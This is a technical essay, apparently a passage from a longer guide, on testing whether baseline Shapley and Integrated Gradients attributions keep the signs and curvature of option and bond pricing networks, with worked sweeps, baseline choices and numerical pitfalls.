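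The problem starts at q = 0, where the number of shares hasn't changed but still has an attribution of −2p. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients always give an unchanged feature zero, because in baseline Shapley switching a feature that already has its final value changes nothing, and the formula for Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. So the gap in the proof doesn't affect either method.

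The converse fails even for a well-known method. Chen takes an example from Friedman and Moulin, the function

f = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

with f = 0 at the baseline (0, 0). It increases in both features. Doubling both features doubles f, so its slopes are constant along any straight line from the baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives the first feature

A₁ = x₁x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)²

This is never negative, so average individual monotonicity holds. But with x₂ = 1, A₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.19 as x₁ rises from 1 to 3, even though f rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Baseline Shapley attributes half of f to each feature, so its attribution to x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

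### Curvature, measured from the baseline

For second derivatives, Chen and Gao look at the average slope,

sᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(x) / (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

which is the attribution per unit of the feature's move. They compare two explicands that differ only in feature i, one farther above the baseline (xᵢ) than the other (x*ᵢ), so that xᵢ > x*ᵢ > x'ᵢ.

| Axiom | Price in feature i | Requirement | Pricing instance |
|---|---|---|---|
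| Increasing marginal effect | Increasing, convex | sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(x*) | Call, in the stock price |
| Diminishing marginal effect | Increasing, concave | sᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ(x*) | Covered call, in the stock price |
| Reverse diminishing marginal effect | Decreasing, convex | sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(x*) | Bond, in the interest rate |

(A covered call is a share held together with a sold call. Its value is S − C, which rises with the stock ever more slowly.)

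For a call, the average gain attributed to each dollar of a stock price rise should be larger when the rise is larger. For a bond, the average loss attributed to each percentage point of an interest rate rise should be smaller when the rise is larger. For the ten-year bond, baseline Shapley attributes a loss of 3.93 per point when the rate rises to 5% and 3.16 per point when it rises to 10%. Integrated Gradients gives 3.61 and 2.64.

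The table leaves out prices that are decreasing and concave, such as the put in log-moneyness at the stock price of 60 considered earlier. Linearity covers this case, because the negative of such a price is increasing and convex. The inequalities don't depend on whether the price increases or decreases. They require the average slope to rise when the price is convex and to fall when it is concave.

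### Curvature of the curve itself

Someone who plots an attribution curve next to a price curve will probably compare their shapes by eye. That amounts to a different condition. If f is convex in feature i, the attribution curve should be convex too:

Aᵢ(xᵢ + h) − 2·Aᵢ(xᵢ) + Aᵢ(xᵢ − h) ≥ 0

for every xᵢ and every step h in the range, where only feature i varies. This is stricter than the average-slope axiom. A convex curve that starts from zero at the baseline has a rising average slope, since the line from the starting point to the curve gets steeper as the curve bends upwards. But the average slope can keep rising after the curve has begun to flatten. It rises whenever the latest dollar earned more than the average dollar so far, even if it earned less than the dollar before it.

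For example, we can apply Integrated Gradients to the Black–Scholes price of the earlier one-year call with a strike of 100, using a baseline where the stock price and strike are both zero. The other inputs are the same in the baseline and the explicand, so their attributions are zero. Along the straight line from the baseline, the ratio of stock price to strike is constant, so Delta is too. The stock's attribution is therefore S·N(d₁) and the strike's is −K·exp(−rT)·N(d₂), which are the two terms of the Black–Scholes formula.

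| Stock price | Call price | Stock's attribution | Average slope | Rise in attribution from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.86 | 17.75 | 0.222 | – |
| 90 | 5.09 | 38.68 | 0.430 | 20.93 |
| 100 | 10.45 | 63.68 | 0.637 | 25.00 |
| 110 | 17.66 | 87.53 | 0.796 | 23.85 |
| 120 | 26.17 | 107.57 | 0.896 | 20.04 |
| 130 | 35.44 | 123.72 | 0.952 | 16.15 |

The average slope is exactly Delta here, and it rises all the way because Gamma is positive. So the attribution passes the increasing-marginal-effect axiom. But the last column peaks and then shrinks, while the call's own gains per ten dollars keep growing, from 3.23 to 9.27. Differentiating S·N(d₁) twice gives

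−φ(d₁)·d₂ / (S·σ²·T)

which is negative whenever d₂ is positive, or above a stock price of 97.0. From there upwards the price is convex and the attribution curve is concave. Whether Integrated Gradients "preserves Gamma" in this example depends entirely on which condition the tester had in mind, so a test report should name it.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, a paper from July, restated the marginal-effect axioms with differences instead of derivatives. They explain language models that read financial text. Words have no distances between them, which leaves an average slope undefined. Their premise for the increasing case is that the model's output rises from the baseline value x' to a middle value x* and on to the final value x, and that

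f(x') − 2·f(x*) + f(x) ≥ 0

where only feature i varies and the inequality holds for every setting of the other features. The attribution must then rise by at least as much on the second step as on the first, and neither step may lower it. They illustrate the diminishing version with a sentiment score for company news. Going from no adjective to "stable" earns an attribution of 0.57, and going on to "strong" adds only 0.38.

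This version works for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives can't be used here. With numerical features, the three points should be evenly spaced. Otherwise even a straight line can satisfy the premise. For example, if f(x) = x and the points are 0, 1 and 10, the expression equals 8.

The new axiom does not fully test convexity, because one of its three points is always the baseline. In the Black–Scholes example, the stock's attribution rises by 0.83 between stock prices of 0 and 60 and by 106.75 between 60 and 120, so the attribution satisfies the axiom. The flattening appears only when all three points are away from the baseline, such as 100, 110 and 120.

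### Two features at a time

Chen and Gao mention Vanna among the Greeks in common use, but their second-order axioms follow one feature at a time. The natural condition for a mixed derivative is this. If ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 throughout the range and feature i is above its baseline, then for every c > 0

Aᵢ(x with xⱼ raised by c) ≥ Aᵢ(x)

The inequality comes from how the price changes when feature i moves from its baseline x'ᵢ to its explicand value xᵢ and every other feature stays fixed. The derivative of that change with respect to xⱼ is the integral of the mixed derivative from x'ᵢ to xᵢ. If xᵢ is above its baseline and the mixed derivative is positive, the change increases with xⱼ, and feature i's attribution should reflect that. If xᵢ is below its baseline, the integral runs backwards and the inequality reverses. It also reverses if the mixed derivative is negative.

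For the bond, the mixed derivative in the rate and the principal is −T·exp(−rT), so raising the principal should make the rate's attribution more negative. Doubling the principal to 200 lowers it to −39.35 under baseline Shapley and −36.08 under Integrated Gradients. For a Black–Scholes call, the mixed derivative in stock price and strike is −S·Gamma/K, which is never positive, so a higher strike should lower the stock price's attribution when the stock has risen. Stock price and volatility are harder to test because Vanna changes sign near the money, so no single inequality holds on both sides.

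Cost-sharing theory has conditions on how one user's demand affects another's bill, but they don't transfer well to attributions for pricing models. Moulin and Sprumont propose a Solidarity axiom, under which a second user shouldn't pay more while a third pays less when one user demands more. Attributions for a call option should violate this axiom. When the stock price rises, the mixed derivatives imply a higher attribution to an interest rate above its baseline and a lower one to a strike above its baseline.

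### Explicands below the baseline

Chen and Gao assume "without loss of generality" that every feature of the explicand is at or above its baseline value, but this is seldom true in real comparisons. In their option example, four of the five features are below the baseline and only volatility is above it.

The usual justification is to replace the feature S with −S, so that a fall in the stock price becomes a rise in the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi use this device to convert attribution problems into cost-sharing problems. This substitution is legitimate for methods with affine scale invariance, which means that a feature's attribution doesn't depend on the unit, zero point or direction of its scale. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both have this property.

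The assumption is harmless for the first-order axioms. If the price never decreases as a feature increases, the attribution should have the same sign as the feature's change from the baseline, and the attribution curve should rise on both sides of the baseline.

Reversing the axis changes the sign of the slope but leaves convexity unchanged. A call is increasing and convex in S but decreasing and convex in −S. For a stock that has fallen, the call therefore belongs in the same row of the axiom table as the bond. The average-slope requirement is unaffected, since the average slope must rise in both rows.

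The flip does destroy a link between convexity and demand monotonicity. An attribution is the feature's distance from its baseline times the average slope. Above the baseline, an increasing convex price should have an average slope that is non-negative and rising. The distance also grows, so the attribution can't fall. Any method that satisfies average individual monotonicity and the increasing-marginal-effect axiom therefore also satisfies demand monotonicity here.

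Below the baseline, a rise in the stock price brings it closer to the baseline, which raises the attribution, but can also increase the average slope, which lowers it. Suppose that the baseline stock price is 100 and a method gives a call an average slope of 0.3 at a stock price of 80 and 0.7 at 90. The attributions are 0.3 × (−20) = −6 and 0.7 × (−10) = −7. Both signs are right, and the average slope rises with the stock price, as it should, but the attribution falls by 1 when the stock price rises from 80 to 90.

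| Price, in the given feature | Side on which the curvature secures demand monotonicity |
|---|---|
| Call, in the stock price | Above the baseline |
| Put, in the stock price | Below the baseline |
| Bond, in the interest rate | Below the baseline |
| Covered call, in the stock price | Below the baseline |

Chen and Gao prove that Integrated Gradients preserves demand monotonicity for increasing convex prices, and they give the call's stock price as the example. When their assumption is stated explicitly, the theorem covers a call only while the stock is at or above its baseline. It also covers a put while the stock is at or below its baseline, though this isn't clear from their wording.

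## Choosing the baseline and running the sweep

The expected sign of an attribution, and the theorem that covers it, depend on which side of the baseline the explicand is on. The tester picks the baseline, and this choice affects the result more than any other. The test is a sweep in which the tester varies one feature, holds everything else fixed, and compares the attribution curve with the model's price curve.

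### The procedure

1. Fix the baseline, and fix the explicand's values for every feature except the one under test.
2. Choose evenly spaced grid values for that feature, on both sides of its baseline value.
3. Compute the model's price at each grid point with the other features at their explicand values. Repeat with them at their baseline values and at several settings in between.
4. Compute the feature's attribution at each grid point.
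5. Compare the signs of the attributions, their first differences, average slopes and second differences with those the price curves imply. Then raise one other feature and check which way the attribution moves.
6. Record where each disagreement occurs, which condition it breaks and by how much.

Step 3 requires several price curves because the sign pattern has to hold everywhere between the baseline and the explicand. A network's price curve can look correct at the explicand's volatility but have the wrong slope at the baseline's volatility.

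The small sweep below applies Integrated Gradients to the ten-year bond. The explicand has a principal of 100, and the baseline has a principal of 80 and a 4% rate.

| Rate | Price | Rate's attribution | Change from the row above | Average slope, per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81.87 | 13.41 | – | −6.70 |
| 3% | 74.08 | 6.36 | −7.05 | −6.36 |
| 4% | 67.03 | 0 | −6.36 | undefined |
| 5% | 60.65 | −5.73 | −5.73 | −5.73 |
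| 6% | 54.88 | −10.90 | −5.16 | −5.45 |

The price is decreasing and convex in the rate. The attribution is positive below the baseline rate and negative above it, and it falls at every step. Its second differences are 0.69, 0.63 and 0.57, and its average slope rises from −6.70 to −5.45, so both curvature conditions hold. Raising the principal to 110 tests the cross difference. The attribution goes from −5.73 to −6.04 at a 5% rate and from 6.36 to 6.71 at 3%, as the negative mixed derivative requires.

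The average slope is undefined at the baseline because the feature hasn't moved. Very close to the baseline, dividing by a small distance magnifies numerical error, so it's safer to leave those points out of the average-slope comparison.

### Moving more than one feature

If the baseline principal had also been 100, the sweep would have tested nothing. Only the rate would have differed from the baseline, so its attribution curve would have been the price curve shifted by a constant, as with a single feature. This happens with any complete method that gives unchanged features zero attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this zero-attribution rule as a separate axiom called missingness. The dummy property doesn't imply missingness, because it only covers features that the model ignores.

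A useful sweep therefore needs at least one other feature that is away from its baseline and interacts with the feature under test. Moving a feature that only adds a constant to the price doesn't make the test harder. With five features, the other four can each be above or below the baseline, which gives 16 combinations, few enough to run them all.

Chen and Gao meet this requirement. In their main sweep, the S&P 500 index runs from 1,300 to 1,500, and the other four features all differ from their baseline values. For instance, the strike is 1,150 rather than the baseline's 1,396, and the time to maturity is 0.2 years rather than 0.59.

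The grid should cover both sides of the baseline because violations may appear on only one. Chen and Gao also swept a put from 1,220 to 1,320 around a baseline of 1,250 and found that Integrated Gradients violated demand monotonicity. Their theorem rules out such violations at or below the baseline when the price is decreasing and convex, so a grid that stopped at 1,250 would have shown none unless the network itself had the wrong signs. A two-sided grid also gives a quick check on the code, since the attribution should be zero when the swept feature equals its baseline value.

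### Four possible baselines

The next table gives baseline Shapley attributions for one bond against four baselines. The bond has a 5% rate, a principal of 100 and a price of 60.65. The last three baselines are invented but plausible.

| Baseline | Rate | Principal | Rate's attribution | Principal's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0 | −19.67 | 80.33 |
| Sample mean | 4% | 80 | −5.74 | 12.77 |
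| Typical bond | 4% | 100 | −6.38 | 0 |
| Yesterday | 5.1% | 100 | +0.60 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The last one is positive because the rate has fallen since yesterday, so a tester who expects a negative sign for rates without checking the baseline would report a false violation. Sarpong and Commey sensibly hold that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the attribution as the only correct one.

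Zero is the default baseline in a lot of software. It has a clear meaning for the bond, since a bond with no principal is worth nothing. It also works when the features are positions instead of market data, as in *RiskTrace* (2026), which starts from the empty portfolio. Zero is a bad choice for an option. The Black–Scholes formula divides by σ√T, which is zero when volatility or time to maturity is zero, and a network will return some number for a stock price of zero even though the training data included no such price. Completeness then makes the attributions depend on that arbitrary number. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that model physical systems, recommends a mean baseline where zero is not an admissible value.

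The sample mean keeps each feature in a realistic range. Chen and Gao's main baseline is the average of the call data on the first day. But the model's price at the mean input generally differs from the average price. For the one-year option used earlier, calls with strikes of 80 and 120 cost 24.59 and 3.25, an average of 13.92, while a call with the average strike of 100 costs 10.45. Attributions against the mean input add up to the difference from 10.45, so they are not a comparison with the average price. The mean may also combine values that never occur together.

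Using a typical contract as the baseline avoids the second problem if that contract actually traded. Chen and Gao use a baseline close to the money for their put, with the index at 1,250 and a strike of 1,240. But somebody has to decide what "typical" means. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and I can't see why option data would be an exception.

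### Yesterday's market as the baseline

Banks' daily profit-and-loss attribution takes yesterday's market as its baseline. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international bank capital rules, requires one version of the daily profit to be calculated by revaluing yesterday's closing positions with today's market data. The regulatory test built on this calculation compares two series of total daily profit over 250 days, by rank correlation and by distribution. It doesn't check any signs, because it doesn't cover how the profit divides among the features.

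In *Profit and loss attribution*, Flaig and Junike (2023) compared the usual ways of dividing a profit or loss among risk factors, using a US corporate bond held by a European investor from 2003 to 2022. Changing one factor at a time, and resetting it before changing the next, left an average of 0.3% to 0.4% of the bond's nominal value unexplained. Changing the factors in sequence without resetting them explained everything, but in 2022 the currency's share varied by up to 1.9% of nominal across the six possible orders. They recommend averaging over all orders, which is baseline Shapley with the earlier date as the baseline.

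Flaig and Junike's second example contains an error that a sign test can catch. A European investor holds the S&P 500 and hedges the dollar with forwards, sized to the index's opening level. During 2003 the index rises from 880 to 1,110 and the dollar falls from 0.95 to 0.79 euros. Flaig and Junike report that the currency contributed +20.45 euros. But the hedge covers only 880 points, so when the index is above 880, a fall in the dollar reduces the portfolio's value. The currency's contribution therefore can't be positive. Their own formula gives zero if the dollar moves first and 1,017.7 − 1,054.5 = −36.8 if it moves second, an average of −18.4.

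Using yesterday's inputs as the baseline has two drawbacks for testing. First, daily moves are small, so the features barely interact and almost any complete method passes. A tester can keep this baseline but should sweep over moves as large as those in the desk's stress scenarios. Second, some features never change from day to day, such as the strike of an existing option, so their attributions are always zero.

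Adding up daily attributions causes a different problem: a currency can have a nonzero total even when the exchange rate ends where it started. Suppose a foreign share costs 100 dollars and a dollar is worth 1 euro. On Monday the dollar rises to 1.10 euros, which adds 10 euros to the share's value. On Tuesday the share rises to 120 dollars, which adds 22 euros. On Wednesday the dollar falls back to 1 euro, which subtracts 12 euros. The currency's total is −2 euros. Each daily attribution has the right sign, so the test should use the daily attributions, not their total.

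### False alarms from the integration

Chen gives the common numerical version of Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient at n evenly spaced points ending at the input being explained. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, uses 50 points, which can be far too few for second differences.

Take the model max(0, S − K), which is a call's value at expiry and also a single ReLU unit. The baseline has S = 100 and K = 110, the explicand has K = 100, and S varies above 100. The gradient in S is 0 until the straight line crosses the kink and 1 afterwards. The exact attribution is (S − 100)²/(S − 90), which is convex. These are its second differences on a one-dollar grid:

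| Stock price | Exact | 50 points | 300 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.022 | −0.160 | −0.027 | 0.020 |
| 112 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 113 | 0.016 | 0.040 | −0.007 | 0.016 |
| 114 | 0.014 | −0.260 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 115 | 0.013 | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.014 |

With 50 or 300 integration points, the sweep produces two false violations. They appear because the computed attribution jumps each time the kink passes an integration point as S rises. Using 10,000 points removes them, as would splitting the integral at the kink.

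The completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the attributions and f(x) − f(x'), is a useful warning if the tester compares it with the second difference being measured. At a stock price of 111, the true price difference is 11, and the attributions sum to 11.34 with 50 points and 11.06 with 300. The gap of 0.06 with 300 points is almost three times the second difference, even though it is only about half a percent of the price difference. For comparison, Sarpong and Commey's sample report for an image classifier quotes an integration error below 1%.

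A small gap doesn't prove that each attribution is accurate, because errors can cancel. For x₁² − x₂², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1), 20 points give attributions of 1.05 and −1.05 instead of 1 and −1, but the gap is still zero. A better check is to double the number of points and see how much each attribution changes.

That change also suggests a tolerance. If each attribution may be off by up to ε, a first difference may be off by up to 2ε and a second difference by up to 4ε, so violations smaller than these bounds are inconclusive.

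A wider grid step also helps. The second difference of a smooth curve grows roughly with the square of the step, while the integration error doesn't grow with it. With a five-dollar step, 300 points give 0.54 at a stock price of 111, close to the exact 0.57. A very small step makes the result less accurate, and rounding adds further error, as it did for the price curve. Running the sweep in 64-bit arithmetic largely removes the rounding error but doesn't reduce the integration error.

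### False alarms from sampling

Baseline Shapley values can be computed exactly for five features, so there is no reason to sample. Exact values for 30 features would require computing about a billion prices, so the usual approach is to average over a random selection of feature orders.

The bond with a zero baseline shows how sampling noise can reverse the direction of a change, even though nobody would sample with two features. At a 5% rate, the rate's contribution is −39.35 if the principal switches first and 0 otherwise, so an average over 100 random orders has a standard error of about 2. Moving the rate to 5.1% should lower the attribution by 0.30. If the tester draws 100 new orders at 5.1%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8, and the attribution moves the wrong way about 46% of the time.

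Reusing the same orders at every grid point fixes this. If the principal switches first in 44 of the 100 orders, the attribution goes from −17.31 to −17.58. Both magnitudes are too small, but the attribution changes in the right direction. This works in general because, within one order, the swept feature's contribution is a price that depends on its value minus a price that doesn't. The sampled curve is therefore an average of the model's price curves, each shifted by a constant, and it keeps any slope or curvature sign that they share.

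*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) recommends that banks comparing two runs of a loss forecast fix the random seed and store the sampled orders. It also suggests pairing each order with its reverse (with two features, one pair gives the exact answer) and sampling until the standard errors fall below a preset threshold. For a sign test, that threshold should be based on the differences between grid points.

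Errors in the code can also produce false passes. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues, 2021) includes a short sampling routine that draws new sets of already-switched features at every call. As printed, the routine picks the size of each set from a range that shrinks for features later in the list. For the last feature the set is always empty, so the routine returns the effect of moving that feature alone from the baseline. The resulting curve trivially passes the slope and curvature tests. The attributions generally do not add up to the price difference, so a completeness check would expose the mistake.

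### What a test report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions of this kind. They do not present it as an agreed standard, but it also suits a sign test well.

| Checklist item | Entry for a sign test |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The fitted network, its activation function, and whether it returns a price or something else |
| Features and display | Stock price or log-moneyness; signed attributions in currency |
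| Baseline | Every value, and the date if it is a market state |
| Meaning of an absent feature | For baseline Shapley, the feature takes its baseline value |
| Path or sampling | Number and placement of integration points, or number of orders |
| Axioms | What is proved for the method, and which conditions the sweep tested |
| Approximation | Largest completeness gap, effect of doubling the points, seed, standard errors |
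| Sanity check | Whether the attributions change when the network's weights are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | One measure of each |
| Known failure modes | For example, correlated features or prices outside the training data |

The display entry matters more here than in most studies. *AGOP-IxG*, for instance, converts all attributions to absolute values that sum to 1, which is fine for ranking features but removes the signs.

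A sign test also needs entries missing from the checklist: the expected sign pattern, the evidence that the network has that pattern, the grid, the tolerance, and the number, location and size of the violations. For the bond sweep above, the entry could be: "We varied the rate from 2% to 6% in one-point steps, with a principal of 100. We used Integrated Gradients with the exact integral and a baseline rate of 4% and principal of 80. The price is decreasing and convex in the rate for every positive principal. We found no violations in sign, slope, average slope or second difference. We checked the cross difference only at rates of 3% and 5%, with the principal raised to 110."

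## Baseline Shapley values: signs kept, at the cost of unseen inputs

A baseline Shapley curve is an average of the model's price curves, each shifted by a constant, whether it is computed exactly or from sampled feature orders. This structure makes the proofs in this area very short. However, some of the averaged curves describe market conditions that never occurred, which is a weakness of the method.

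### An average of price curves

Choose a feature i, and let M be any set of the other features. Let g_M(xᵢ) be the model's price as a function of xᵢ alone, with the features in M at their explicand values and the remaining features at their baseline values. The baseline Shapley value is then

BShapᵢ = Σ w_M · [ g_M(xᵢ) − g_M(x'ᵢ) ], with w_M = |M|!·(n − |M| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every M. The weight w_M is the probability that exactly the features in M switch before feature i in a random order, so the weights sum to one. Five features give 16 sets. The empty set and the set of all four other features weigh 1/5 each, each set of one or three features weighs 1/20, and each pair weighs 1/30.

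The term g_M(x'ᵢ) doesn't depend on xᵢ, so it disappears on differentiation. For every k ≥ 1,

dᵏBShapᵢ / dxᵢᵏ = Σ w_M · dᵏg_M / dxᵢᵏ

For an option, the slope of the stock's attribution curve is a weighted average of 16 Deltas, and its curvature is an average of 16 Gammas with the same weights. If all 16 values in either average have the same sign, so does that average.

For the one-year call with a strike of 100, Integrated Gradients gave the stock price an attribution curve that was concave above 97.0, but Baseline Shapley gives it a curve that is convex throughout. The baseline sets the stock price and strike to zero and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Baseline Shapley then averages the ordinary call price, C, and the price of a call with a strike of zero, which is worth exactly one share, S. The stock's attribution is therefore (S + C)/2. As the stock price goes from 80 to 130 in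 ten-dollar steps, this attribution rises by 6.62, 7.68, 8.61, 9.25 and 9.64.

Baseline Shapley values don't preserve the sizes of the sensitivities. At a stock price of 100, the attribution curve has a slope of 0.82, while the call's Delta is 0.64. Anyone who used that slope as a hedge ratio would buy too many shares.

### What follows from the average

For demand monotonicity, raise xᵢ by c. The attribution changes by

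Σ w_M · [ g_M(xᵢ + c) − g_M(xᵢ) ]

and no term is negative if the model never decreases in feature i. Chen gives this proof. Starting from xᵢ = x'ᵢ, where the attribution is zero, yields average individual monotonicity. Second differences work the same way, so the attribution curve is convex wherever all the price curves are.

The average-slope condition follows too, because a convex attribution curve that is zero at the baseline has a rising average slope.

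To check the cross-derivative condition, suppose the explicand value of another feature j rises by c. If j isn't in M, g_M uses j's baseline value and nothing changes. If j is in M, the bracket changes by the mixed derivative, integrated from x'ᵢ to xᵢ and from xⱼ to xⱼ + c. Feature j switches before feature i in half of all orders, so the terms that change carry only half of the total weight. The attribution's response therefore keeps its sign but is diluted. For the ten-year bond with a zero baseline, doubling the principal from 100 to 200 adds 39.35 to the loss from a rate rise to 5%, but moves the rate's attribution by only 19.67.

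Chen and Gao prove that baseline Shapley satisfies average individual monotonicity, demand monotonicity and all the marginal-effect axioms. Their proof for the marginal-effect axioms has a gap. They set the price at the baseline to zero, but then also assume the price is zero when feature i is at its baseline value and other features have moved from theirs. The bond's price is 0 when the rate and principal are both zero, but 100 when the rate is zero and the principal is 100. Subtracting g_M(x'ᵢ) fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

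The averaging argument is also somewhat more general than the theorem. It holds on both sides of the baseline, and the average-slope condition requires only convexity, whether the price rises or falls. The versions that use differences don't require derivatives, so they cover ReLU networks and tree ensembles.

The most useful gain for a tester is that the price needs to move in the right direction on only 16 curves. *Explaining Risks* states its monotonicity condition for Shapley values as an inequality between prices at the mixed inputs. A tester can plot the 16 curves, and if they all rise, the attribution curve must rise too. If the attribution curve falls, at least one of the 16 falls or the code has a bug. A rising attribution curve doesn't show that all 16 rise, because averaging can hide a few that fall.

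Sundararajan and Najmi derive from the cost-sharing theorems that, under minor technical conditions, baseline Shapley is the only method that combines demand monotonicity with completeness, linearity, the dummy property, affine scale invariance and symmetry. (Symmetry means that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.) The guarantees above concern one feature's attribution at a time, so baseline Shapley can still fail a test that compares two features per unit of change.

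Chen and Guo extend the argument to text, where derivatives don't exist. In their company-news example, the attributions of 0.57 for "stable" and 0.95 for "strong" are computed from the scores of FinBERT, a language model tuned to the sentiment of financial text. The sentence has two other phrases, each with an explicand wording and a baseline wording, which makes four settings. If "strong" scores at least as high as "stable" in all four, its attribution can't be smaller. Chen and Guo appeal to the meaning of the words, but the guarantee depends on FinBERT's scores for the eight sentences formed by using each word in each setting, which are quick to check. A text with n features needs 2ⁿ model calls, so for annual reports they treat all the text under one risk heading as a single feature. An average filing has five headings and needs 32 calls.

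### The market of August to November 2008

An option with five features also needs 32 prices. Two are for the baseline and the explicand, and the other 30 are for mixtures of the two. The mixtures are harmless when the two markets are similar. Chen and Gao's calm example compares an index of 1,433.8 and a volatility of 0.23 with an index of 1,344.8 and a volatility of 0.27, and swapping the volatilities gives two ordinary markets.

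In their crisis example, the baseline is August 1, 2008, with the S&P 500 near 1,270 and volatility, measured by the VIX, near 0.23. The explicand is November 21, with the index at 756 and volatility at 0.81. (ConvexTrade's *VIX Index in 2008* dates the year's high of 80.86 to November 20, a day earlier, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) To separate the effect of the index from that of volatility, baseline Shapley needs prices for a high index with high volatility and for a low index with low volatility. The 2008 data contain neither combination. Volatility tends to rise when stock prices fall, a pattern called the leverage effect.

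The sample may not cover such cases despite its 123,969 option records, because they come from 253 trading days, each with a single VIX value. Records from the same day vary widely in strike and maturity but share nearly the same market state.

To see what the missing prices do, take a six-month put with a strike of 1,000 and, for simplicity, a zero interest rate. Black–Scholes stands in for the network:

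| Index | Volatility | Put price | In the 2008 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 | 0.23 | 5.74 | Yes, the baseline |
| 1,270 | 0.81 | 142.08 | No |
| 756 | 0.23 | 246.46 | No |
| 756 | 0.81 | 342.25 | Yes, the explicand |

The put's price rises by 336.51. Baseline Shapley attributes 220.44 of this to the index, the average of 240.72 and 200.17, and the remaining 116.07 to volatility. Both attributions depend on all four prices. If a network prices the put 40 too low in the second row and 40 too high in the third, 40 points move from volatility to the index. The sum stays the same, so a completeness check won't reveal the error.

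The network's test error won't reveal the problem either. Chen and Gao split the records at random into 75% for training and 25% for testing, so nearly every day appears in both parts. Their root-mean-square test error of 3.85 for puts therefore measures how well the network prices new contracts in market conditions it was trained on. We can infer very little from it about how well the network prices a familiar contract in market conditions that never occurred.

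With all five features, half of the 32 inputs pair one date's index with the other date's volatility. Switching the index alone turns a matching pair into a mismatched one, or the reverse, so each of the 16 differences in the index's attribution contains exactly one price from an unseen market. The same is true for volatility. The strike's attribution is affected less, because its differences involve a mismatched pair only when the strike switches after one of the index and volatility but before the other, which happens in a third of all orders.

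### The convex-domain axiom

Chen and Gao state the complaint as the convex-domain axiom. A domain is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Under the axiom, if a model's training domain is convex and contains both the baseline and the explicand, the method may use the model's values only inside that domain.

Baseline Shapley can fail because it evaluates the model at inputs that may lie outside the training domain. Sundararajan and Najmi describe its paths as following the edges of a box with the baseline and the explicand at opposite corners, while Integrated Gradients crosses the box on the diagonal. A training domain that is a narrow strip around the diagonal is convex and contains both endpoints, but it leaves out the other corners. Baseline Shapley is safe only when the training domain includes every corner, as a full box does.

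Integrated Gradients passes because its path is the straight line. As a minor technical condition, the domain needs some width around that line, because a partial derivative compares inputs on either side of it.

In practice the width matters a good deal. Suppose the training data lay exactly on the line between the two market states of 2008. One could then add to the network any multiple of

σ − 0.23 − 0.58·(1,270 − S)/514

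which is zero everywhere on that line. Adding −300 times this expression changes no price in the data. But it lowers volatility's attribution by 174 under both methods, which would turn baseline Shapley's 116 into −58. Real data have some width and limit this freedom, but a thin cloud of points still says much more about the joint effect of index and volatility than about how to divide it. Staying inside the data is not enough for a reliable sign.

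Market data are also unlikely to form a convex domain. Chen and Gao look at a plot of the index against the VIX and say only that some data lie close to the straight line, which seems fair for their two dates. The line fits less well if the explicand is the last day of 2008. The VIX closed that day at 40.00, and the S&P 500 fund in ConvexTrade's *S&P 500 ETF (SPY) in 2008* closed at $90.24, which corresponds to an index of about 900. Halfway along the line from August 1, the index is near 1,085 and volatility is 0.31. The real index fell through that level in early October, when the VIX was above 45. So the line between two real 2008 markets passes through one that did not occur that year.

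The axiom does not apply to such a cloud because its premise is false, and Integrated Gradients loses its guarantee. Its path still stays closer to the data than the mixed corners used by baseline Shapley, which would include an index near 900 with volatility at 0.23. But a tester should measure this for either method by finding the training day nearest to each market state where the method evaluates the model.

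Whether a domain is convex can also depend on the choice of units, because a straight line in the stock price is a curve in its logarithm. Baseline Shapley uses the same corners with either choice.

### Wrong signs where there are no data

The averaging argument assumes that the network has the right sign at every mixed input. If it has the right sign on every day in its data but the wrong one at mixed inputs, baseline Shapley values may not preserve the sign seen in the data.

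For the same put, the slope of the index's attribution curve around 756 is the average of two Deltas, −0.95 at a volatility of 0.23 and −0.58 at 0.81. The network has learned the Delta at 0.81 from data but has to extrapolate the one at 0.23. If the extrapolated Delta were zero instead of −0.95, the curve would still slope downwards, at −0.29. The slope would become positive only if the extrapolated Delta were above +0.58, which would be a gross error.

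Convexity is much easier to lose. The two Gammas are 0.00085 and 0.00090, so the attribution curve turns concave if the extrapolated Gamma drops below −0.00090. Over steps of ten index points, that threshold corresponds to a second difference of −0.09, while the typical pricing error on contracts from familiar days is 3.85. A sweep would then show a violation of convexity, although the put's price is convex in the index in every market the network was trained on.

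This case violates no theorem, and the attribution describes the network correctly, but it includes behaviour that no user of the network would ever encounter. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this deliberately, manipulating Shapley explanations by training a model that differed from the original only away from the data.

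The effect also occurs without manipulation. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tests an outlier detector on synthetic data where five features are known to cause the outlier. Combining values from different records creates new outliers, and the detector's outputs on these combinations are distributed very differently from its outputs on real data. Shapley values computed from these outputs often don't rank the five features highest.

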